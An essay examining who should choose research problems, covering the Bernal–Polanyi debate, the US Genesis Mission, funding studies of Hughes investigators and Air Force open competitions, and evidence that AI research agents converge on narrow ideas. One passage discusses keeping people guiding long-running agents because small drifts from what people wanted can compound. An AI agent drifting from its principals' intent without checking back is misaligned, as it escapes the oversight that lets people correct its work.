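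But the two kinds of control aren't completely separate. In the early 1930s Soviet officials demanded new grain varieties in four or five years, when breeders needed ten or more. Lysenko promised them even sooner, which careful geneticists wouldn't do. Sponsors who badly want a result are tempted to favor whoever promises it soonest, and may then protect that person's theory from criticism. Bernal himself publicly defended Lysenko after 1948. A planner who chooses only the problem still needs independent people who can report that an approach isn't working, and has to listen to them.

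### Fixing the goal and leaving the route free

An intermediate view accepts Bernal's case for choosing goals and Polanyi's case against choosing methods. Thakur (2025), in *Increasing the Value of Federal Investigator-Initiated Research through Agency Impact Goals*, applies this view to American research agencies. An agency would choose a measurable benefit to people, such as reducing the burden of major depression, with help from scientists and people who have the illness. This resembles Kitcher's ideal but is more modest and practical. The agency would then fund work on several timescales, including better delivery of existing care, new medicines, and basic research that might take decades. Thakur suggests that an agency like the NIH start by applying this approach to 20% of its budget, and wants it to avoid "steering funding to one scientific theory or discipline over another".

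He cites Alzheimer's disease as a warning. The NIH strongly favored one theory of the disease, and competing theories lost ground although nobody banned them. The preference shaped careers and publications, which in turn reinforced it. A funder large enough to support most of a field can narrow the range of answers just by favoring one. The wartime committee's favorite route to penicillin failed, but this did little harm because the committee had also funded the other route.

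It is hard to decide how precise the goal should be. "Reduce the burden of depression" is so broad that a funder could approve almost any study of the brain, which would give research little direction. "Develop a drug that blocks this receptor" is easy to check, but it fixes the approach in advance, and a better treatment might not be a drug. Goals that describe a benefit to people are probably safer to assign than goals that describe a product because they allow more approaches, though progress toward them takes much longer to measure.

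### Directing agents instead of scientists

The case for free research rested partly on what scientists are owed. A chemist who has to drop a beloved problem loses something, even if the number of discoveries doesn't fall. Nobody has shown that a research agent would lose anything similar, so the case for letting agents choose their problems has to rest on results alone.

Agents also use scarce computing time. A scientist who thinks about a private puzzle in their spare time takes nothing from anyone, but an agent that spends a week on one uses chips that could have been used for something else. Someone therefore has to set priorities, though this doesn't show that people would set better ones than the agent.

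A stronger reason is that people live with the consequences of research. An agent fascinated by how viruses spread might do excellent work on making them spread faster. Even an agent that was very good at choosing problems would be choosing risks and benefits for people who had no say. This argument holds even if steering leads to fewer discoveries. On its own, though, it supports letting people refuse dangerous work more clearly than it supports letting them assign every problem.

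In 2026 some AI safety researchers argued that people must keep guiding agents as they work, not just choose the problem at the start. An agent working alone for days or weeks makes many small decisions. If it lacks a good researcher's taste, small departures from what people wanted can add up. The danger is greater in exploratory research, because there is no clear endpoint to check the work against and one early mistake can ruin all the later work built on it.

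Agents still need room to change course, but they can describe what they have found and ask first. One agent's questions take little of a person's time, but a person overseeing a thousand agents can't answer them all promptly, so some will have to decide for themselves or wait.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Genesis Mission is an example of a government choosing problems for AI research. In the November 2025 order that launched it, the White House compared it with the Manhattan Project but committed no money. According to Byte Back's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows. The American Institute of Physics reported that the administration planned to update its list of problems every year.

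Since then the department has followed something close to the intermediate view. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited teams to bring their own AI methods to the listed challenges. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the mission had a first-year group of 297 projects by October and announced $159 million for 12 larger awards. One of these teams will simulate a fusion device, and another will speed up calculations about the basic particles of matter. Few people need the particle calculations for anything practical soon, so this plan leaves some room for basic research, as Bernal said a plan could.

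The mission's budget is less settled. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* on November 23 that about 15 agencies had joined and that companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. Congress had not yet passed the mission's 2027 funding. Both chambers had rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work. The department announced its first projects only in July, so it's too early to count discoveries.

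Kitcher's standard would be hard for the mission to meet. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* quotes the order's stated aims, which include "energy dominance" and "global strategic leadership" as well as faster discovery. The department sought advice from universities and companies on its challenges, but nobody organized a process to find out whether informed citizens would have chosen the order's aims or put more weight on health or cheaper housing.

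The mission may also displace research that scientists would have proposed themselves. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. If the mission does displace other research, the discoveries that research would have led to will be lost. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended the rule by citing a decline in groundbreaking proposals, while thousands of scientists objected. The wartime committee let the military name its problems but relied on expert panels to judge the proposals, a safeguard the new rule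 would remove.

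## The view that no research agent is unsteered

Bernal held that whoever pays for research already directs it. The third position applies a similar idea to AI agents. If their training and instructions always point them toward some problems, the relevant comparison is between deliberate and accidental steering.

Put that way, the claim is close to trivial, because human choices have causes too. A young chemist picks up a taste in problems from a supervisor, and Polanyi thought this was how science passed on good judgment. So an agent's interests aren't bad just because something shaped them. The position matters in practice only if accidental influences lead agents to worse problems, or fewer problems, than people would choose for them. There is now some evidence on whether they do.

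### Where an agent's default topics come from

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe several of these influences. They accept that AI systems are useful collaborators. Their criticism is of autonomous work in the natural sciences, and they exempt mathematics, where a computer check can show within seconds that a proof has failed. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid that carries ions inside a battery.

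A good solid electrolyte has to conduct ions quickly, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be possible to manufacture in bulk. Existing software can generate candidate materials with whatever property a user specifies, but somebody has to judge which property is limiting batteries. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI distorts this judgment through the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. Conductivity is a convenient number to optimize, so it may become the target even if the real bottleneck is manufacturing.

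The scientific literature adds another bias, because journals mostly publish successes. Several laboratories may have tried a family of materials and given up on it without leaving a record that an agent could learn from. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Developers then train models further to give answers that human raters prefer, which tends to make their answers less varied. An agent looking for a new electrolyte may therefore propose another member of the LLZO or NASICON families, which already dominate the literature. On this account, adding a second agent as a critic doesn't help much, because the critic can only choose among the first agent's ideas.

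Bisht and colleagues tested whether models converge, though not on electrolytes. They gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers on materials and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, answers about the materials papers had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from one model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. For biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. By another measure, ten hypotheses about a materials paper from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

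Some of this agreement comes from the task, since every model was given the same paper to extend. Ten human experts might also have agreed a good deal, and the experiment compared models only with other models. The experiment also can't show that training on human preferences caused the convergence. But it suggests that a laboratory won't get much more variety by consulting every major company's model than by asking one model repeatedly. This matters for the objection that human scientists are biased too. Bisht and colleagues reply that science corrects individual biases through replication and rival groups, and that a second AI model is a poor rival if it produces the same ideas.

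### Benchmarks as an unplanned research agenda

In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) discuss benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to measure progress. When scientists publish a test in their field, developers improve their models on it. The models then become more useful in that field than in fields without a test, and research there speeds up relative to the rest. Whoever chooses the problems for an influential benchmark therefore helps decide which sciences accelerate, probably without thinking of it as research policy.

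Spelda and Stritecky want reviewers of new benchmarks to consider this effect as well as whether the problems are valid. Their suggestion is to favor tests whose scores are hard to predict from existing ones. Suppose a model's results in algebra and programming already predict how it will do on a new physics test. The physics test probably rewards the same skills, so it gives developers no reason to work on anything new. A test of planning fieldwork in ecology might. (Scores on a badly made test are also hard to predict, because they are mostly noise, so reviewers still have to check validity.)

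*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes how benchmarks gave AI research clear signs of progress and helped it absorb new talent, but discouraged exploration beyond building larger models. Someone worried about accidental steering can cite this as a case of tests narrowing a science. But the field still went on to produce today's research agents, so pursuing fewer directions doesn't always lead to fewer discoveries. The paper itself treats that success as a challenge to the belief that progress needs exploratory research.

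### Predictions that make themselves true

Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, examines systems that predict what scientists will discover or recommend ideas to them. Their builders usually present them as forecasting tools and judge them by accuracy. Khosrowi objects that scientists may act on a forecast and help make it come true. For example, a program might predict that researchers will soon connect two topics, and a funder who believes it might pay for ten projects on the connection. If those projects produced papers, the forecast would be accurate even if all ten were a waste of money. Testing the program on old papers avoids this problem, but only shows that it can guess what people would have done anyway.

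Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that such a system could have on research:

- Acceleration: people make the same worthwhile discoveries sooner.
- Expansion: they pursue worthwhile ideas that they would otherwise have missed.
- Misdirection: they take up poor ideas that they would otherwise have left alone.
- Foreclosure: they drop worthwhile ideas that they would otherwise have pursued.
- Prevention: they avoid poor ideas that they would otherwise have pursued.

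Telling these apart requires knowing what people would have done without the system, and also which ideas were worth pursuing. The second is hard to judge. Scientists may be likely to connect two topics because the connection is promising, or because well-funded people at well-connected universities happen to work on both. Recommending the connection because it is likely confuses what scientists will do with what they should do. Some researchers have built a system to suggest "alien" hypotheses that human experts would be unlikely to consider. Khosrowi replies that an idea isn't worth pursuing just because nobody else would pursue it, either.

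The argument is stronger for research agents than for the systems Khosrowi mainly discusses, because a scientist can ignore a system's recommendation, while some agents always act on their own top suggestion.

One remedy is for people to set the goals and let the machine look for ways to reach them, much like the intermediate view between Polanyi and Bernal. Khosrowi doubts that this is enough. Goals often change during research, as when researchers working on machine learning found problems of fairness that few people had set out to study. Users also can't easily see which other values a system has absorbed, and under pressure to publish they may not look. He adds that most of these systems don't let users state their goals, but this hardly applies to agents that take instructions in plain language. His other objections are good reasons to check on an agent during a project, but they don't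 show that people shouldn't choose its goal.

### Agents that were told to explore

If accidental influences are weak, telling an agent to explore should be enough to overcome them. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this with five agent designs and five language models, which produced 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. Each agent started from five related papers and had to propose a new idea. Tang and Yang asked for novelty in all the instructions, and in one set they demanded ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Four of the designs could also search for other papers available at the time.

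Tang and Yang compared the ideas with human papers, using embeddings to measure distance. A larger distance means less similar content.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the following year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
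| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

For the first measure, the human papers were starting papers from the same area. For the others, they were later papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

The agents asked a question that was absent from the starting papers in only 10.5% of their ideas, but proposed a new method in 90.4%. The five papers supplied as background therefore fixed the problem almost as firmly as an assignment would have. This is the best evidence for the third position, because nobody had told the agents to keep the same questions, and their instructions explicitly told them to explore.

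The gap in breadth is only 7.5%, but it appears in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. The gap in distance from the starting papers is larger, but the comparison is a bit unfair to the agents. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor technique and be about something else entirely, whereas each agent was given all five.

The citation result is weak. New ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the real ones. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than the score for any of the five designs (0.411 to 0.427), so the size of the gap depends on the averaging method.

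Newer models might do better, since four of the five were fairly small and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is no longer among the best. GPT-5.4 closed the citation gap, scoring 0.472 against 0.464 for people. But its ideas were the most alike, with an average distance of 0.518 against 0.585 for human papers. Better models might have better ideas and less variety, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

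Agent Laboratory, the design with the boldest instructions, produced ideas furthest from its starting papers, at 0.382, but those ideas were closer to one another than any other design's. Telling every agent to be different may just lead them all to similar new ideas. These agents only proposed ideas, but agents that carried out research, including Anthropic's and those in Fujimura's development runs, also converged.

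### Scientists who "work to the AI"

AI may also steer the people who use it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that applied AI methods. Batches of these papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many researchers work on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

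Scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data. Their use of it was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This looks like accidental steering, since no one had decided that the questions with the most data were the most important. Individual scientists had a strong incentive to use AI, because those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

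These figures don't show that science as a whole covers less ground. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers doesn't reduce the range that the others cover. Coverage falls only if scientists leave other topics for the crowded ones. The work citing a typical AI paper covered a slightly wider range than the work citing other papers. Most of the AI in the study was also older than today's language models, and the comparison can't establish cause. People chose the problems in all of the AI papers, so having people choose problems may not correct accidental steering.

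Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, uses an economic model to explain why scientists might fit their ambitions to what AI can do. In the model, knowledge is a set of points on a line. If scientists know a drug's effects at doses of 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can fill in the effect at 30 mg but can't say what happens at 100 mg. A scientist decides how far beyond the last known point to aim, a distance $d$. Without AI, a successful result is worth

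$$d - \frac{d^2}{6q}$$

for distances up to $3q$, where $q$ is the amount of uncertainty that the people using the result will tolerate. The second term is the loss from having to guess what happens in the gap. If AI can fill gaps up to a length $X_A$, a result within that range loses nothing and is worth the full $d$.

Suppose $q = 10$ and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the best distance is 30, and the result is worth $30 - 900/60 = 15$. What AI does to this choice depends on its range:

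- With a range of 10, using AI is worth at most 10. The scientist ignores it and still aims for 30.
- With a range of 20, a result at 20 is worth 20, which beats 15. The scientist pulls back from 30 to 20.
- With a range of 40, the scientist aims for 40, further than before.

Ambition therefore falls when AI is moderately capable and rises when it is very capable. In the model, this fall doesn't occur if research is expensive enough. Gans also counts the drop from 30 to 20 as a gain, because people can do more with the nearer result.

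The model contains no data, and its AI is a tool for people who apply research, not an agent that does research. It also assumes that AI can't go beyond what is already known, which is hard to reconcile with agents that have solved long-open problems in mathematics. It is useful here mainly for showing that a narrowing like the one Hao and colleagues measured could be temporary, and needn't be a loss while it lasts.

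### Whether variety improves results

A narrow search does harm only if a wider one would find more. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 past machine-learning competitions. They measured the variety of each agent's opening ideas by their Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

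where $p_i$ is the share of ideas that use model type $i$. If every idea uses the same type, the entropy is 0. If the ideas are split evenly among five types, it is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32. Agents with more varied ideas tended to win more medals, which the benchmark awards for scores that would have placed well against the human competitors.

The study also shows how a seemingly technical choice can accidentally steer what an agent investigates. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model, o3, inside two programs that managed its prompts and its search. In one program, two types of model accounted for 70% of the agent's opening ideas, while in the other the four most common types accounted for 68%.

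To test whether variety causes success, the researchers told some agents running another model, DeepSeek R1, to propose similar ideas. Across 22 competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version of the agent and 8.4 in another. About half of the fall came from two competitions in which the agents kept trying to use the same language model and running out of time. Variety helped partly by giving agents other ideas to try when they couldn't make one work, and agents that program better will need that less. Changing the randomness of the model's output had no effect on medals.

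The more varied agents were also steered. They were told to find a different solution each time and to try both simple and complex ideas, and they were given a list of what they had already tried. The experiment therefore compared agents steered toward variety with agents steered toward sameness, which is the comparison we should make according to the third position. The agents steered toward variety did better. But every agent was trying to get a high score on an assigned machine learning problem, where a failed idea takes a few hours of computing. The result may not carry over to choosing a question in biology, where trying five ideas instead of one could take years.

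### Steering to widen the search

If agents cluster because of accidental steering, deliberate steering could spread them out, for example by changing their workflow. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) presents an agent that develops each proposal over several rounds, using a fixed set of operations on a graph. On 40 topics, its proposed methods were more novel than those from a single prompt or from an earlier system called The AI Scientist, though not significantly more novel than those from another competing system. When a separate agent carried out the ideas, they also won more head-to-head comparisons than ideas from the other AI methods. So some of the narrowness comes from how people build agents, and they can reduce it. Adding variety doesn't reliably help, however, as Ran and colleagues' study of molecule searches showed.

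Another way is to give agents different starting points. Suppose there are ten possible directions and 20 agents. Left alone, each agent has an 80% chance of choosing one of two familiar directions, and otherwise picks one of the remaining eight at random. Each agent then has a 2.5% chance of choosing any particular one of those eight, and the chance that no agent chooses it is $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%. On average, nearly five of the eight would go untried. A director could cover all ten by assigning two agents to each, even with no idea which was best.

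The director would also have cut the number of agents on the two familiar directions from about 16 to 4. If those directions are familiar because they are the most promising, that would be a mistake. The studies of clustering show that agents leave a good deal unexplored, but give little evidence about whether it is worth exploring. Tang and Yang's citation score tries to measure this, but it isn't accurate enough to settle the question.

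The third position does not support every kind of steering either. Assigning agents to different areas or approaches widens the search, but giving them all the same famous problem narrows it further. A list of problems from a popular benchmark could also narrow it, even if experts had chosen each one carefully. Funders could also address the shortage of data by paying people to collect it on neglected questions. This would take much longer than rewriting a prompt, but it would give both scientists and agents a reason to work on those questions. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which presents the work of Hao and colleagues, argues that without "deliberate intervention" scientists will go on refining what they already know.

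## Do people make more breakthroughs when funders specify less?

Polanyi thought that researchers choose better problems than planners do. If he was right, scientists should make more breakthroughs when their funders specify less. Funders vary a good deal in how much they specify, so economists can compare the results. The two most useful comparisons involve biomedical scientists with different kinds of grant, and small companies competing for US Air Force money. In both, the recipients with more freedom did better, though for the scientists it is hard to tell whether freedom was the reason.

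### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints biomedical scientists and lets them take their research in any direction. The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a project the scientist has described in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes.

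The institute picked people who were already doing unusually well. Nintil, a blog on science and progress, sets out the raw figures as ratios of the average Hughes investigator to the average control:

| Papers | Ratio before appointment | Ratio over whole career |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |

The gap widened by more than the table shows, because the career totals include papers from before the appointment. For instance, if the controls had published half of their top-1% papers by then, the ratio for later papers alone would be about 3.0, compared with 2.28 for whole careers.

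Azoulay and colleagues tried to remove the head start as follows:

1. They estimated each scientist's probability $p$ of getting an appointment. They used facts such as career age, degree, type of laboratory, past NIH funding, and the number of highly cited papers with the scientist as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory.
2. They gave more weight to controls who resembled likely appointees. The usual weight for a control is $p/(1-p)$, so someone with $p = 0.5$ counts as one person and someone with $p = 0.1$ counts as a ninth of a person.
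3. They compared changes in output, not levels. If Hughes investigators went from 2 top papers to 4 while the weighted controls went from 2 to 3, the estimated effect would be 4/3, or an increase of 33%.

By their preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of top-1% papers by 96%.

Hughes investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of greater risk-taking, since an institute that only selected promising scientists shouldn't cause more failures. But flops rose no faster than papers in general. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a given paper was about as likely to flop as before (1.35/1.39 = 0.97) and about 40% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96/1.39 = 1.41). This looks more like the result of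 better work, or better scientists, than of greater risk-taking.

Hughes appointments seem to have moved investigators to different subjects more than to newer ones. Librarians attach standard keywords to biomedical papers, and the keywords on Hughes investigators' papers changed more after the appointment than the controls' did. A wider range of journals also cited their work. Their papers' keywords were also newer, but Nintil points out that the difference was only about 0.027 years, or ten days, and one of the estimates was not statistically significant.

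### Doubts about the size of the effect

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind the 96% figure is more easily biased if the two groups were already following different trends. Their simpler estimate was 43%.

Both figures hold only if the weighting made the groups comparable, and Nintil doubts that it did. The institute interviewed candidates and could read their papers, while the statistical model used only the career data and accounted for 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. Suppose two scientists have each published three top papers, one through ability and the other partly through luck. The weighting treats them as equals, but a good committee may be able to pick the abler one. In later years the lucky scientist falls back toward the average, and the difference looks like an effect of the institute's support. The controls' output of top papers did fall after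 the appointments, as this explanation predicts. The gap between the most successful scientists in each group also suggests that the groups weren't comparable. The top control ended up with 38 top-1% papers and the top Hughes investigator with 144, although there were more than five times as many controls.

Azoulay and colleagues replied that, before the appointments, the two groups were well matched on the novelty of their topics and on the range of journals citing them, so the institute hadn't obviously chosen people who were already exploring more. Candidates also couldn't apply and had to be nominated by universities, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists selected themselves, though universities presumably knew what the institute liked. Azoulay and colleagues conceded that the judges might have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something important.

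Some of the effect is probably real, but 43% is a safer estimate than 96%, and even the 43% may partly reflect selection. If freedom raised the number of breakthroughs by 43%, a steered breakthrough would have to be worth 1.43 times as much as a free one for steering to break even. At 96%, it would have to be worth 1.96 times as much. Medical needs can easily differ in importance by more than that, so Bernal could still be right even if the larger estimate is correct.

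### What came with the freedom

The NIH-funded scientists had also chosen their own topics, since an R01 is normally an investigator-initiated grant. Unlike the Hughes investigators, they had to describe a project beforehand and show results on it fairly soon. The study therefore compares two groups who both chose their own problems, though the Hughes investigators could change theirs more easily.

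The Hughes investigators also had more security and more money. The institute provided about $1 million a year and renewed more than 80% of appointments, so a typical investigator kept the support for about sixteen years. The first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review got two more years of funding to wind down. Investigators had to spend 75% of their time on research. Many also held NIH grants, so part of their work was still tied to projects they had described in advance.

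Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, conclude that it isn't clear which of these differences mattered. The cause could be how the institute selected people, its longer terms, or the fact that it didn't demand preliminary data and early results. This matters for research agents because a director can assign an agent a problem and still give it a long run, a large budget and permission to fail. If only those conditions helped the Hughes investigators, assigning problems to agents might not lead to fewer breakthroughs.

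Other programs vary the amount of money along with the freedom. The NIH's Pioneer award gives a scientist $700,000 a year for five years, about twice the size of an ordinary grant, based on a broad research plan. Nintil reviews an evaluation in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by 35 scientists who won the award from 2004 to 2006 and by several comparison groups. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers close to those of Hughes investigators and well above those of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have paid for about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. The evaluation didn't work out which option bought more top papers per dollar, which a funder with a fixed computing budget would need to know.

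The MIRA program at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, gives scientists more freedom but less money. Its grants fund a laboratory's whole program of research instead of specific aims. They generally last five years and are meant to give laboratories "greater stability and flexibility", according to NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. AAMC's *NIH funds more long term grants* reports that scientists took an average funding cut of about 12% in return. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reports that established scientists with MIRA grants still published significantly more papers a year than matched scientists with ordinary grants. Among early-career scientists, the first groups to get MIRA grants published more and the later groups did not, though they had had less time.

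Extra money therefore can't fully explain the success of flexible grants. More secure funding still could, because FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reported that 86% of MIRA grants won renewal, compared with 45.3% of R01s. The MIRA comparison also measured papers and citations, not breakthroughs. Even so, the institute was convinced, and by 2025 more than 70% of the scientists it funded through grants of this general kind had a MIRA.

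A funder could settle much of this by choosing at random which of its good applicants get flexible grants. Meanwhile, observational work continues. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a University of Sussex project on the slogan "Fund People not Projects".

### The Air Force's open competitions

The US Air Force unintentionally made it easier to separate the effect of freedom of topic from that of generous funding. It runs competitions to fund applied research by small firms. Traditionally, it specified the technology it wanted in each competition, often in great detail. In one, it asked firms to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials".

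By the mid-2010s officials worried that this system wasn't producing much. The same firms kept winning awards without developing anything that the military or anyone else used. The large contractors had also become less innovative than similar firms outside defense. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that they produced about 15% more innovations than those firms in 1976 but 15% to 40% fewer by 2019, judging by patents and citations.

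In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. It kept running its conventional competitions, with the same review process and sometimes the same reviewers. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied to either kind of competition between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. It followed them until early 2023.

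Winners are usually better firms than losers, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the award's effect. Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a method that relies mainly on firms near the cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many of the top scorers won. Suppose there is money for ten awards, and the firms ranked tenth and eleventh score 81 and 80. They are almost equally promising, but only one gets an award. If firms just above the cutoff do much better on average than firms just below it across many competitions, the award is the likely reason.

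This works only if nobody can push a favored firm over the line. The evaluators scored separately, and their scores often didn't match the final result. 81% of applicants either won with a sub-score lower than some loser's or lost with a sub-score higher than some winner's. The main analysis used every firm, adjusted for rank, and gave more weight to firms close to the line. Using only the two firms closest to the line on each side gave similar results.

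The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chances of each later outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | +11.4 | −8.6, not significant |
| Venture capital | +12 | no effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | negative, weakly significant |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 | no effect |
| Further awards from the same program | no effect | positive, weakly significant |

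A patent counts as original if it draws on many fields. Its originality score is $1 - \sum_j c_j^2$, where $c_j$ is the share of its citations that go to patents in class $j$. A patent that cites patents in only one class scores 0, and one that splits its citations equally among four classes scores 0.75.

The margins of error are wide, so the direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. The effect of winning an award is also different from how often winners succeeded. Many firms with conventional awards went on to get military contracts, but similar firms that narrowly lost did so about as often. Winning a conventional award seemed to lead only to another award.

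The open awards were smaller, so more money can't explain their advantage. A first open award was about $50,000 for three months, while a conventional one was $150,000 for nine. Conventional awards had shown no benefit even before the open competitions began in 2018, so the gap didn't arise just because the open competitions drew the good ideas away.

### Whether the narrow topics were to blame

The open competitions attracted different firms. Almost 10% of applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% in the conventional competitions, and more of them came from places like Silicon Valley. Perhaps an award does more for a startup than for an established military supplier, whatever the topic. Howell and colleagues checked this in several ways.

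They first adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. When they split the firms by age, the gains in military contracts and original patents came from the older firms, the opposite of what the startup explanation predicts.

They then looked for differences among the conventional competitions. For each competition, they used embeddings to measure how much the proposals varied in their similarity to the average proposal. Varied proposals suggest a loosely worded topic. On this index the open competitions averaged 0.65 and the conventional ones 0.21. Winning had a more positive effect on the number, originality and citations of a firm's patents in the broadest third of conventional competitions than in the rest, where it reduced patenting. Proposals could also vary because firms misread a badly written topic, but that would hardly explain why the winners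 did better.

The most convincing check used 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. For these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7, after adjustments. Winning a conventional award had almost no effect. The open award's effect on venture capital was no longer significant, so it may depend more on which firms apply.

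Unseen differences between firms could explain some of the gap in military contracts and venture capital. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that Howell and colleagues tried, they would explain about half of it. The rest of the gap is still good evidence that naming a narrow technology was a mistake.

This is much weaker evidence against naming only a field. Howell had earlier found that the Department of Energy's awards to small firms did have positive effects, and that department's topics are much broader, such as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". The energy program also had more newcomers, which may partly explain the effects, but its results fit those of the broader Air Force topics. Most of the harm seems to come from specifying the problem or the product, so an agency that specifies only the area may lose little.

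### Success by the funder's own standard

None of the Air Force outcomes is a breakthrough in the scientific sense. The program paid for applied research, and Howell and colleagues measured the results that the military and Congress wanted, which were technology that the military would adopt, new firms, and commercial success. Too little time had passed for them to use citations to the open winners' patents.

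Some of the success may not involve new discoveries. In July 2019 Aevum, a firm that designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award. In September it got a $4.9 million launch contract from the Air Force. Two months of research can't have produced much of that technology, so the award must have mainly introduced the firm to the Air Force. The open competitions were therefore at least partly a way of finding technology that already existed, though the increase in patents suggests that other firms did invent something.

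The study's outcomes are harder for a planner like Bernal to dismiss than a count of highly cited papers, which he could answer by saying that the research was meant to be useful. The Air Force got less of what it wanted when it specified exactly what would be useful to it than when it let firms decide. Military contracts are a reasonable measure of usefulness to the military, because it can't use technology from the program without a further contract.

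The open competitions weren't free research in Polanyi's sense either. Firms had to show that somebody in the Air Force might want to buy what they were making, and officials judged every proposal. Firms could choose how to pursue a fixed goal, much as Thakur recommends for research agencies.

### Fear of failure

People may do better with less direction because direction makes them cautious. Someone who has promised a funder a particular result can't easily explain abandoning it for something more interesting. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for this caution in more than 100,000 rounds of NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. They tested whether the NIH renewed risky grants less often than safe ones, adjusting for the scientist, institution and kind of grant.

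The NIH was less likely to renew risky grants. Roughly 45% of all grants won renewal. When Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the riskiest tenth with the safest, the renewal rate was 9.5 percentage points lower for grants that had produced extreme hits and flops, and 11.1 points lower for work that displaced earlier research instead of building on it. It was also lower for scientists who worked on different topics from their peers (4.0 points) or from their own earlier work (6.9 points). The gaps were larger for newcomers and in newer areas of research. Some penalty could be sensible, since many risky projects are bad. But among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones later earned more citations in patents, which suggests that the NIH was setting the bar for them too high.

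A scientist who loses a grant may have to lay people off or close the laboratory, so proposing something safe is rational. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, 78% said they would change their research a lot if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Franzoni and Veugelers write that young scientists in Europe published less work that was highly novel after the European Research Council turned them down, apparently to prepare a safer application. Academics also take on more novel projects after getting tenure, when a failure can no longer end their careers.

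If loosely funded scientists do better because they are less afraid of losing their jobs, then assigning problems to AI agents should reduce discoveries much less than it does for scientists, since agents have no laboratory to lose. The same is true if loosely funded scientists do better because people work harder on problems they picked themselves.

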